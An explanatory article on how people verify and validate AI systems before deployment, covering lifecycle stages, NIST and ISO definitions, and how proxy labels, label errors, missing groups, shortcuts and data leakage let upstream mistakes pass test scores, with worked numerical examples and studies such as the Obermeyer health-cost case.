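# Human verification and validation of AI outputs before deployment, and how earlier errors pass unnoticed

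## What verification, validation and the interpretation stage mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input and produces an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text or a command to another program. People can check these outputs before an organisation lets them affect real decisions. Engineers divide this checking into verification, which compares a system with the specification its builders worked from, and validation, which compares it with its users' needs in the setting where they will use it. The practice is older than modern AI. In the early 1970s the US Army sponsored the first significant programme of independent verification and validation, for its Safeguard missile defence system, and NASA and the European Space Agency later adopted the practice.

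AI is harder to check because a machine-learning model gets its rules from data. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. If people chose the wrong task, collected unrepresentative data or recorded wrong answers, the model learns the mistake. Developers often take the test cases from the same data, so a faulty model can still pass.

An AI model is the mathematical core that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system is the model plus the software around it. A system may contain several models. For example, a voice translator can use one to turn speech into text, another to translate the text and a third to speak the result. For neural networks, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and count the interface and other components as part of the system.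 People use the whole system, so a good result for a model alone doesn't show that the system works well.

### The lifecycle and its variants

Builders and regulators describe the making of an AI system as a lifecycle, a series of stages from first idea to retirement. A typical version appears in *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It follows ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. First, a team defines the problem the system should solve and picks a type of model. Second, the team gathers, cleans and formats data, and labels them if the model is to learn from examples with known answers. Third, it trains and tunes the model. Verification and validation are the fourth stage. The organisation then deploys the system, which means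 making it available to users, and operates and monitors it. EDPS adds continuous validation for systems that keep learning in use, then re-evaluation and retirement.

When verification or validation reveals a fault in the model, EDPS's remedy is to retrain it. Retraining works for a badly trained model, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen problem, because the new model is trained for the same task on the same data. To fix that, the team has to return to the first or second stage. Lifecycle diagrams with one-way arrows make this look like an exception.

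Other bodies divide the sequence differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws and standards borrow, has published more than one version. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) has four phases, the first of which combines planning, data and model building. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised by governments in 2024, has seven phases, including a single phase to "test, evaluate, verify and validate", and notes that the phases often repeat and need not run in order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also uses seven phases for AI in health care, but it includes problem definition in planning and design, and ends with an evaluation of real-world performance. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI,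 uses three parts (design, development and deployment), and the stages within them overlap.

*AI lifecycle from a data-driven perspective* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed literature from 2020 to 2024 and showed how much AI lifecycle models disagree. The review kept 86 of some 22,000 publications and found twenty distinct models with between four and nineteen stages. Many stages had different names in different models, such as "data acquisition" and "data collection". Some names also had more than one meaning. "Model evaluation" sometimes meant choosing between candidate models before deployment and sometimes meant judging the whole project afterwards. Stages also overlapped, since "design" could be one step or a whole phase running from defining the problem to preparing the data. Wang and colleagues combined the models into their own, which has three phases and ten stages.

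Their comparison sorts the contents of the twenty models under sixteen stage headings, none of which is "validation". Twelve of the models have a stage for model evaluation, five have one for model testing, and three have neither. Seven have no stage for understanding the business problem, where a wrong specification usually starts. A team may do the missing work under another name, but a manager who follows one of these schemes to the letter could reach deployment without being told to ask whether the system suits its users. Outsiders also learn little from an organisation's report that it "evaluated" its model unless it says when and against what.

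Most of the schemes are compatible with a simple order of stages for tracing errors: problem definition, data, model building, verification and validation, deployment, and monitoring. A mistake at an early stage is an upstream error for every later stage.

### Verification, validation and testing

The clearest current definitions come from *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment ahead of a fuller draft. It covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Evaluation is the broad term for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are both types of evaluation, with different goals.

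NIST borrows the goals of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international standards on quality management. The goal of verification is to ensure that "design and development outputs meet the input requirements", meaning the specification. The goal of validation is to ensure that the finished product will "meet the requirements for the specified application or intended use". In the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm put the same distinction into two questions that engineers still repeat, "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation.

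Verification and validation can fail independently. Suppose a client's specification calls for an answer within one second and the system takes two. The system fails verification, but it may still be valid if users never notice the delay. A system that meets its specification but doesn't meet its users' needs does more harm, because the paperwork looks complete.

The two checks also require different knowledge. Verification requires the specification and the system, so an engineer who has never met a user can do it, and the result should be the same anywhere. According to NIST, validation requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's particular requirements, which takes insight into the people who will use the system. A claim of validity therefore always applies to a particular setting. A tool that suits a large city hospital may not suit a rural clinic with different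 patients and fewer staff, even if the code is the same.

When an organisation buys AI, neither the developer nor the end user knows everything that a full check requires. The developer knows the model in depth but usually cannot see how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. A supplier can verify its product, but it can't validate the product for a customer it has never studied. EDPS therefore still places verification and validation at the start of carrying out the contract when an EU institution buys a system instead of building it.

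NIST treats testing as one of several evaluation methods, in which someone measures a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure. Examples include counting how many questions from a fixed set a system answers correctly and sending it many queries at once to see how it handles the load. User interviews and surveys are not tests in this sense, but they can supply evidence for validation. An organisation could assess user satisfaction by breaking it down into small metrics and testing those automatically, or by asking users about it as a whole. The metrics give more consistent numbers but may miss what users care about.

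Whether a test helps verify or validate a system depends on what the tester compares the result with. An accuracy of 95 per cent on a fixed set of cases verifies the system if the specification required 95 per cent on those cases. The same figure helps validate the system only if the cases resemble those users will bring and the answers recorded as correct are the ones users need.

The word "validation" has other meanings besides NIST's. Machine-learning engineers commonly divide their data into a training set, a "validation set" and a "test set", and use the validation set during development, for instance to decide when to stop training. This is part of building the model and involves no user or setting, so a team can truthfully say that it "validated" a model in this sense without having validated it in NIST's. Usage also varies outside AI. An older glossary from the engineering body IEEE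 defined software validation as determining whether software satisfies specified requirements, which is close to what NIST means by verification. When a supplier describes a product as validated, the buyer should find out which kind of validation took place.

### Three meanings of interpretation

The word "interpretation" is equally ambiguous. In the OECD's early work on AI, it meant a step inside the system. Sun and colleagues quote a 2019 definition of model interpretation as "the process of deriving an outcome from a model". The OECD's four-phase lifecycle could therefore list "model building and interpretation" before verification and validation. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* uses the usual example of credit scoring, in which a system combines data on borrowers with rules that people supply and produces a score as a recommendation on whether to grant a loan. The part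 of a system that acts on the output may be a machine or a person. Sun and colleagues point out the odd result that, on a strict reading, scoring software would count as an AI system only when combined with the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan.

Interpretation can also mean judging what outputs and test results show. Someone must decide, for example, whether a model's accuracy is good enough, for whom, and compared with what. NIST stresses that many findings about AI systems are probabilities, not certainties, and that whoever receives them has to understand this. It wants evaluation reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how far they generalise. Readers can misinterpret even a sound report, and EDPS lists "interpretation bias" (drawing skewed conclusions from outputs or performance figures) as a separate risk.

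Interpretability is a property of a model, the degree to which a person can understand how it reaches its outputs. EDPS gives the example of a formula for house prices: 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postcode. A reader can work out that a house of 100 square metres with four rooms and a postcode score of 2 is priced at 205,000. A person can't trace the output of a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays in this way, but engineers can add a tool that marks the parts of the image that most influenced a result. EDPS calls this explainability, which means explaining a single decision rather than the whole mechanism.

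Interpretability helps with judgement but can't replace it. Anyone reading the house-price formula can see that another 100 square metres adds only 5,000, half as much as one more room. A person who knows property would find that suspicious, but only a comparison with real sales would show whether the formula is wrong. A team can judge even an opaque model quite well by comparing its outputs with what later happened.

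From here on, "interpretation stage" means the point between a model producing outputs and the decision to use it, when people judge what the outputs and test results mean. The term also covers the OECD's older sense wherever a person does the reading, as when a loan officer looks at a score and decides what it says about an applicant. It leaves out software that turns a score into a refusal by a fixed rule, because nobody interprets anything there. (Somebody did interpret something earlier, when choosing the rule.)

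### Review before release and review in use

People can review a model's outputs before release or while the system is in use. In pre-release review, they examine outputs and test results before anyone acts on them, and decide whether to release, change or drop the model. During in-use review, a person checks individual outputs, such as one applicant's score or one patient's scan, and usually decides whether to accept that one output.

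The OECD's classification framework (2022) makes a related division between AI "in the lab", before deployment, and AI "in the field", after it. It links the lab to risk management in advance and the field to risk management after the fact. In the framework, data, model and task apply in both places, but the people affected and the economic setting apply only in the field. This is a fair description of common practice, and it shows a weakness in that practice. Validators need to know about the people and the setting, so reviewers who stay inside the lab cannot validate a system even if they verify it thoroughly.

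Even a sound pre-release review eventually goes out of date. The OECD notes that a system's users, capabilities and breadth of deployment can change after release. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because a system's surroundings change even when the system does not.

### Random error, bias and a worked case

Reviewers at either moment are looking for two kinds of error. Random error makes some results too high and others too low, with no pattern. Bias systematically pushes results in one direction. There is no single accepted definition of bias in AI, but EDPS says the term commonly refers to unfair, prejudiced or systematically incorrect results that favour or disadvantage certain groups of people or types of input.

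Collecting more data reduces random error but not bias. If each of *n* independent measurements misses the true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*, their average typically misses by about *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 10, the average of 100 measurements is typically off by about 1. But if a badly set instrument also adds 5 to every measurement, the average will be off by about 5, and taking more measurements will only make people more confident in the wrong figure.

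Suppose, for example, that a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to fall seriously ill again after going home, so that nurses can telephone them. The data available are its own records, so the specification is to predict which patients will return to this hospital within 30 days. Of 1,000 patients who go home, 150 are readmitted within 30 days, 100 to the same hospital and 50 to another. A model that met this specification perfectly would flag only the 100 who returned to the same hospital and miss the 50 who went elsewhere.

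The model passes verification. It also scores 100 per cent on any test that uses the hospital's past records, because those records count patients who went to another hospital as having stayed well. But it misses 50 of the 150 patients the nurses ought to call. About one in eighteen of the 900 patients it marks as low risk will soon be back in hospital.

The 50 also live nearer the other hospital, so they are not a random third, and one part of the county gets fewer calls. If clerks had lost a third of the readmission records by accident, the gaps would have been spread evenly across the districts. Ten more years of the same records would have the same bias, and retraining would repeat it.

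An engineer comparing the model with its specification probably wouldn't notice this error, since the two agree. A discharge nurse who knows where patients from the eastern villages go when they feel ill could notice it at once, if somebody showed her the specification or a list of low-risk patients by district and asked her about it. At the interpretation stage, it is useful to ask what patients labelled "low risk" are at low risk of. A manager who takes the label to mean "will stay well" is inferring more than the model predicts.

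The hospital had collected its records to run its own wards, not to track people's health across the county. The OECD warns that when data collected for one purpose are used for another, the objective they approximate can differ from the task's ideal objective. NIST gives an example from security, in which an organisation wants to know whether an AI system is secure but defines security as the security of the model. Its evaluators may work carefully and report accurate findings, but those findings do not reflect the security of the system because nobody examined the infrastructure the model runs on.

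## How errors in problem choice, data and labels survive into test scores

Developers usually split one body of data at random, train the model on the larger part and score it on the rest. This is a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised its training cases, because it will fail on new ones. But a random split makes the two parts alike, including in their faults. If clerks entered a tenth of the answers wrongly, roughly a tenth will be wrong in each part, often in the same way. If the data contain no children, developers cannot train or test the model on them.

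*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses three overlapping circles to compare what the model has learnt (M), what the training and test data contain (D), and what the real situation requires (S). Ordinary evaluation mainly measures the overlap between M and D, by counting how often the model's outputs match the recorded answers. If the data contain a pattern that doesn't belong in the real task, such as a past preference for hiring men, a model can learn the pattern and score well. If the situation includes patients whom nobody recorded, those patients are in S but outside D and M, so they don't affect the score. Wrong labels can do damage even where all three circles overlap, because the data may contain the right cases with the wrong answers.

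Nobody can draw the S circle completely, as Maghool and Ceravolo acknowledge, so their scheme doesn't yield a number. It does show that a reviewer needs information about the real situation that didn't come from the same data. In the earlier hospital example, D held readmissions to one hospital and S included readmissions anywhere. Only someone with information from outside the hospital's records could see that readmissions to other hospitals were missing.

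Earlier errors can make a test score misleading in four common ways: through a proxy label, wrong reference labels, groups missing from the data, or shortcuts.

### A proxy label

A proxy label is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want to predict. The best-documented case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified the top-scoring 3% of patients for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

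The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did this well and did not use race as an input. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no racial difference.

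The difference appeared when the researchers compared patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' illness. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

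An outside evaluation by the Society of Actuaries had not exposed the problem. The Society compared the ten most widely used products of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model learnt to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
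|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer would choose the first of these models if ranking them by cost, and the last if ranking them by illness. The right ranking depends on the programme's purpose, so no test can settle the choice. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim of such programmes is to save money. But they object that the programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, which total cost represents poorly.

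Doctors who saw the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, the Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

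Later research on the same case showed that a proxy label can also lead developers to choose the wrong inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) tested the common belief that more information never hurts a prediction. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, while the other used only the 128 of those that described current health. However many patients the programme could take, the smaller model found more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

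Their other example, which uses arrests as a proxy for crime, shows why. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. The person in that district probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. If the district itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. A model given the district as an input therefore predicts arrests better but crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for this in models where the added input has a linear effect. Leaving the input out improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. A team that improves its test score by adding such an input makes the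 model worse at predicting the true outcome.

Choosing a better label does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the health-cost case and compared three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. However, the method can only choose among outcomes already recorded.

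### Wrong reference labels

A team can choose the right thing to predict and still record it wrongly in the labels. How these labeling errors affect the test score depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labelers.

Suppose every case has a yes/no answer. The model is truly right with probability *a*, and the label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the model. The model matches the label when both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*, since there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

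measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the model is right 95% of the time and 5% of labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 90.25% + 0.25% = 90.5%. A perfect model would score 95%. Independent label errors therefore make any model that is right more than half the time look worse than it is. They don't change which of two models scores higher, because they only multiply the gap between them by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the label error rate. With 5% of labels wrong, a 10-point gap becomes 9 points.

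A model that has learnt the labelling errors can score higher than its true accuracy. Let *e* be the share of test labels that are wrong, and *q* the share of those wrong labels that the model reproduces. The model gains credit for each wrong label it reproduces and loses credit each time it gives the right answer instead, so its measured accuracy minus its true accuracy is *e*(2*q* − 1). The score is too high if the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model reproduces 90% of them, the score is 4 points too high. A model can learn consistent errors this way, such as a clerk's habit of filing one kind of document under the wrong heading, but not random slips.

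*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how common wrong labels were in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The researchers used a statistical method to flag labels that a model's predictions made doubtful, then showed flagged cases to five paid workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, as happened with about half of the flagged labels. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. The figure for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was about 6%.

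They then compared 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking over the whole test set, but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large network, ranked first at matching the original wrong labels and 29th at matching the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Some of this reversal is inevitable, since a model that gives the wrong label for a photograph can't also give the right one. But it also shows that the larger network had learned more of the patterns in the wrong labels.

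Label errors matter more in messier data. Photographs with a correctable wrong label made up 2.9% of the ImageNet cases in this comparison. If they made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues expect many companies' own data to be noisier than these carefully prepared test sets.

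Auditors have since found similar faults in tests of language models. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-language AI model, lists several such audits. One estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test, contain errors. The team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, revised 28 of its 89 tasks. Experts have also rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), publishers freeze a test's labels at release, and developers of later tests often copy them, mistakes included.

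In some tests, wrong labels now account for much of what strong models appear to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs. For each of the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. A test builder who collects the cases that models fail will therefore collect many wrong labels as well as hard cases. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. With the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the audit confirmed 191 errors in these records, and on those pairs a model loses marks for choosing the better answer.

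Many of these audits start from disagreement between models and labels, so they can miss errors that the models have learnt. For *Jais 3*, the developers reviewed every question that at least one strong model got "wrong". Nobody reviewed a question if all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. Northcutt and colleagues checked for this gap by asking experts to review ImageNet photographs that their method had not flagged. The experts disputed the label on 16% of them, which would raise the total error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of the disputed photographs showed two things that each had a valid label, so the higher figure includes many ambiguous photographs as well as mistakes.

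*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can copy labelling errors on a large scale. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco-industry lawsuits, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and CVs. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could check the labels. By those definitions, about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, from 1.5% of the CVs to 31.3% of the letters.

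The best published score on this test is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole set, a perfect classifier would score only 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with just 1.2% of the labels, so it must match the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test pages, which is nearly nine in ten of the mislabeled ones. Its true accuracy is therefore at most about 90.7%. Leakage probably helps models match these wrong labels, since 35.2% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set. Larson and Leach corrected the labels and the other faults they found and retrained 13 models, which scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. The best reached 96.5%, which is lower than the published record but much stronger evidence that a model can sort documents.

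### Groups missing from the data

If a group makes up a small part of the test data, the model can fail on it with little effect on the overall score. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (Ho and Beyan, 2020) cites earlier research on two collections of face photographs, Adience and IJB-A, in which 86.2% and 79.6% of the people had light skin. A face-recognition model that is right for 99% of light-skinned people and 80% of dark-skinned people would score 96.4% on a test set with Adience's proportions. In a city where half the people have dark skin, it would be right 89.5% of the time.

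In this case the developers can find the fault by scoring each group separately. They can also give the smaller group's cases more weight, if they know how far the data under-represent it. Neither method works if the group is entirely absent from the data. The model in the example would then get 99%, and the test report would not show that dark-skinned people were missing unless somebody thought to list them.

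Groups are often missing from data because of how organisations obtain it. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of a study of successful software start-ups that includes only companies still in business. Such a study might conclude that technical founders and plenty of venture capital lead to success, although many failed companies had both.

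There is some evidence that under-representing a group in training data does less harm than biased labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed a share of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data intact and found that under-representation caused less discrimination than people commonly assume. Biased labels did more damage, especially when combined with inputs that reveal which group a person belongs to.

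This result concerns a group missing from the training data. A model may still work for that group if the same signs predict the same outcome in everyone, and Ceccon and colleagues could find this out because their test data included the group. A developer whose test data also lack the group cannot know whether the model works for it.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails under different conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because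 it had learnt to use position and ignore shape.

At least three rules would have earned a top score on the original pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data doesn't show which rule is right. People know that a star is defined by its shape, and they have to build that knowledge into the test, for example by varying position and size. Even a million more pictures with the same arrangement wouldn't help, because all three rules would fit them too.

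Real data contain less obvious versions of this. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had much higher rates than others. Suppose that half of the scans come from a hospital where 80% show pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A model that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from the first and "healthy" for every scan from the second is right 85% of the time without using any information about lungs, but its answers are useless at a third hospital.

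Besides its wrong labels, RVL-CDIP contains a shortcut that models can use to predict a document's category. Lawyers stamped identification codes on the documents, and the codes appear on 92% of the pages. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 16 categories. One of the best models lost 11 points when they removed the codes. On documents from other sources, models that used only the page image lost up to 28 points, while models that used the text lost 3 or 4. Researchers had little chance to notice, because 29 of the 34 published studies that Larson and Leach surveyed tested document classification only on pages from the same tobacco archive.

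A shortcut is easier to detect than a biased label, because a model that relies on a shortcut usually scores worse on data from a new source. A biased label can go undetected if the new source has the same bias. If every hospital in a country records cost in place of need, a model trained on cost at one hospital will also score well at another.

### Perfect scores in every group

Developers who worry about bias often calculate a model's score separately for each group. This works when the labels are right, but if the labels are biased against a group, a model that reproduces that bias can score perfectly for every group.

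In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients, 800 are in group A and 200 are in group B. In each group, 20% need extra care, or 160 people in A and 40 in B. The labels come from clinic records, which include all 160 in A but only 20 of the 40 in B, because the other 20 live too far away to visit. A developer trains a model that reproduces these labels exactly.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
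| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Patients who need care | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Patients whose label says they need care | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Accuracy measured against the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Needy patients found, according to the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Needy patients actually found | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The model is wrong about 20 people in 1,000, all of them needy patients in group B, so its true accuracy is 98%. The formula for copied errors gives the same answer, since 2% of the labels are wrong and the model reproduces all of them, which makes the score 2 points too high. Neither splitting the results by group nor measuring the share of needy patients found reveals the errors, because both use the same faulty labels.

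The one clue in the data is that the labels mark 20% of group A as needing care but only 10% of group B. A careful reviewer might ask why, but couldn't tell from the records, because they would look the same if people in group B really were healthier.

Technical fixes for unfairness run into the same difficulty. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studied a lending example with a biased label and tested fairness constraints, which force a model to treat groups alike by some chosen measure. The constraints that relied on the label failed. Requiring equal approval rates, which doesn't rely on the label, worked for one simple form of bias but not in general. In the patient example, an equal-rates rule would make the model select 40 people in group B, which happens to be the right number, but the labels are no help in choosing the other 20.

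Independently gathered labels reveal the error. Suppose doctors visit all 200 people in group B and examine them without using the clinic's records. They find 40 who need care, compare their list with the model's output and see that the model missed half of them. Examining a random sample would show the same gap less precisely. This works only if the doctors' judgement is independent of whatever caused the original mistake. A second clerk who rereads the clinic's files will agree with the first clerk and the model.

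Obermeyer and colleagues had this kind of evidence in blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which measured illness without relying on cost. But these results exist only for patients who were tested. Ceccon and colleagues point out that medical data often miss illness in people with poor access to care.

Software can find some biased labels without new evidence. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested automatic checks for biased labels in images, including clinical ones. The checks worked while the faulty labels still stood out as anomalies, but became less sensitive once the model had learnt the systematic errors, which is when they are most needed. A small set of clean labels confirmed the bias directly.

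Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise advise collecting the true outcome for a subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train a model on. Where this is impossible, as with crimes that nobody reports, they suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of model depends on them. It did in their arrest example, where the model that left out the district was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data alone could not show which was true.

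## Verification: checking a model against its specification

Engineers usually can't read through a learned model as they can a conventional program, so they mostly check what went into it and measure what comes out. The six main checks all depend on somebody's judgement.

| Check | Upstream error it can catch | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification with thresholds | A target that developer and client understand differently | Which mistakes matter most, and how many are tolerable |
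| Checks on data and processing code | Duplicates, gaps and leakage | Whether each input will be available when the model is in use |
| Independent rerun of the evaluation | Bugs, and scores picked from many attempts | What caused a discrepancy |
| Scores by subgroup | Too few training cases from some groups | Which groups to compare |
| Calibration | Training data in which the outcome was unusually common or rare | How far off a probability may be |
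| Tests with altered inputs | Shortcuts | Which changes ought to alter the output |

### A specification that a model can fail

Suppose a clinic wants a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Verifying the model requires a more specific standard than "accurate". For example, it must find at least 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy ones in photographs from the clinic's own cameras. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a statement like this a contract, meaning an explicit description of expected behaviour that a test could prove wrong.

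The specification needs both thresholds, because a model could find every diseased eye by flagging everyone. The client has to decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones. The guidance also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. A team that sees the results first can choose whichever measure makes the model look good.

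Thresholds also have to allow for chance. If the clinic's test set contains 200 diseased eyes and the model finds 184 of them, its measured rate is 92%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. The model passes if the 90% threshold applies to the measured rate, but fails if it applies to the bottom of the range. Developers often make such ranges too narrow. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested a common method of calculating them on 2,047 datasets. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time. The method averages several test runs as if they were independent, although the models in those runs share much of their training data.

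NIST accepts that people cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria, and "gives sensible advice" is probably one of them. The meanings of "verification" and "validation" are also unsettled. NIST was still inviting comments on them when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* as a draft in August 2026.

### Leakage

Reviewers can search the data for duplicates, missing values and impossible entries, and read the code that prepares the data. For large models, they can often do this only in part, because the training data may be unavailable or too large to review. Leakage is the best-studied fault that these checks can find. It occurs when information that would not be available at prediction time enters training or testing and inflates the model's score.

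*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have the condition, and 270 of those 300 take the drugs. If nobody else takes them, the rule "has the condition if on the drugs" is right for 970 patients, or 97%. But people who haven't been diagnosed yet don't take the drugs, so the rule finds no cases among them.

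Leakage can also come from how developers process data. They often replace a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the people in it. Say a postcode has two patients, one in the training set and one in the test set. If the developer calculates the average before splitting the data, the test patient's own outcome makes up half of the average that the model receives for that patient.

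Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of machine-learning research from 17 scientific fields. All 22 had found leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. The causes were poor separation of training and test data, inputs that the model should not have had, and test data that did not represent the cases the paper made claims about. This definition of leakage is broad enough to include, for example, a study of autism that left out borderline cases, a flaw that earlier writers would have called sampling bias. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed many errors. The 294 papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common leakage is in science as a whole.

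Kapoor and Narayanan then reran research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Of 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and the same four were the only ones to claim that complex models performed better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

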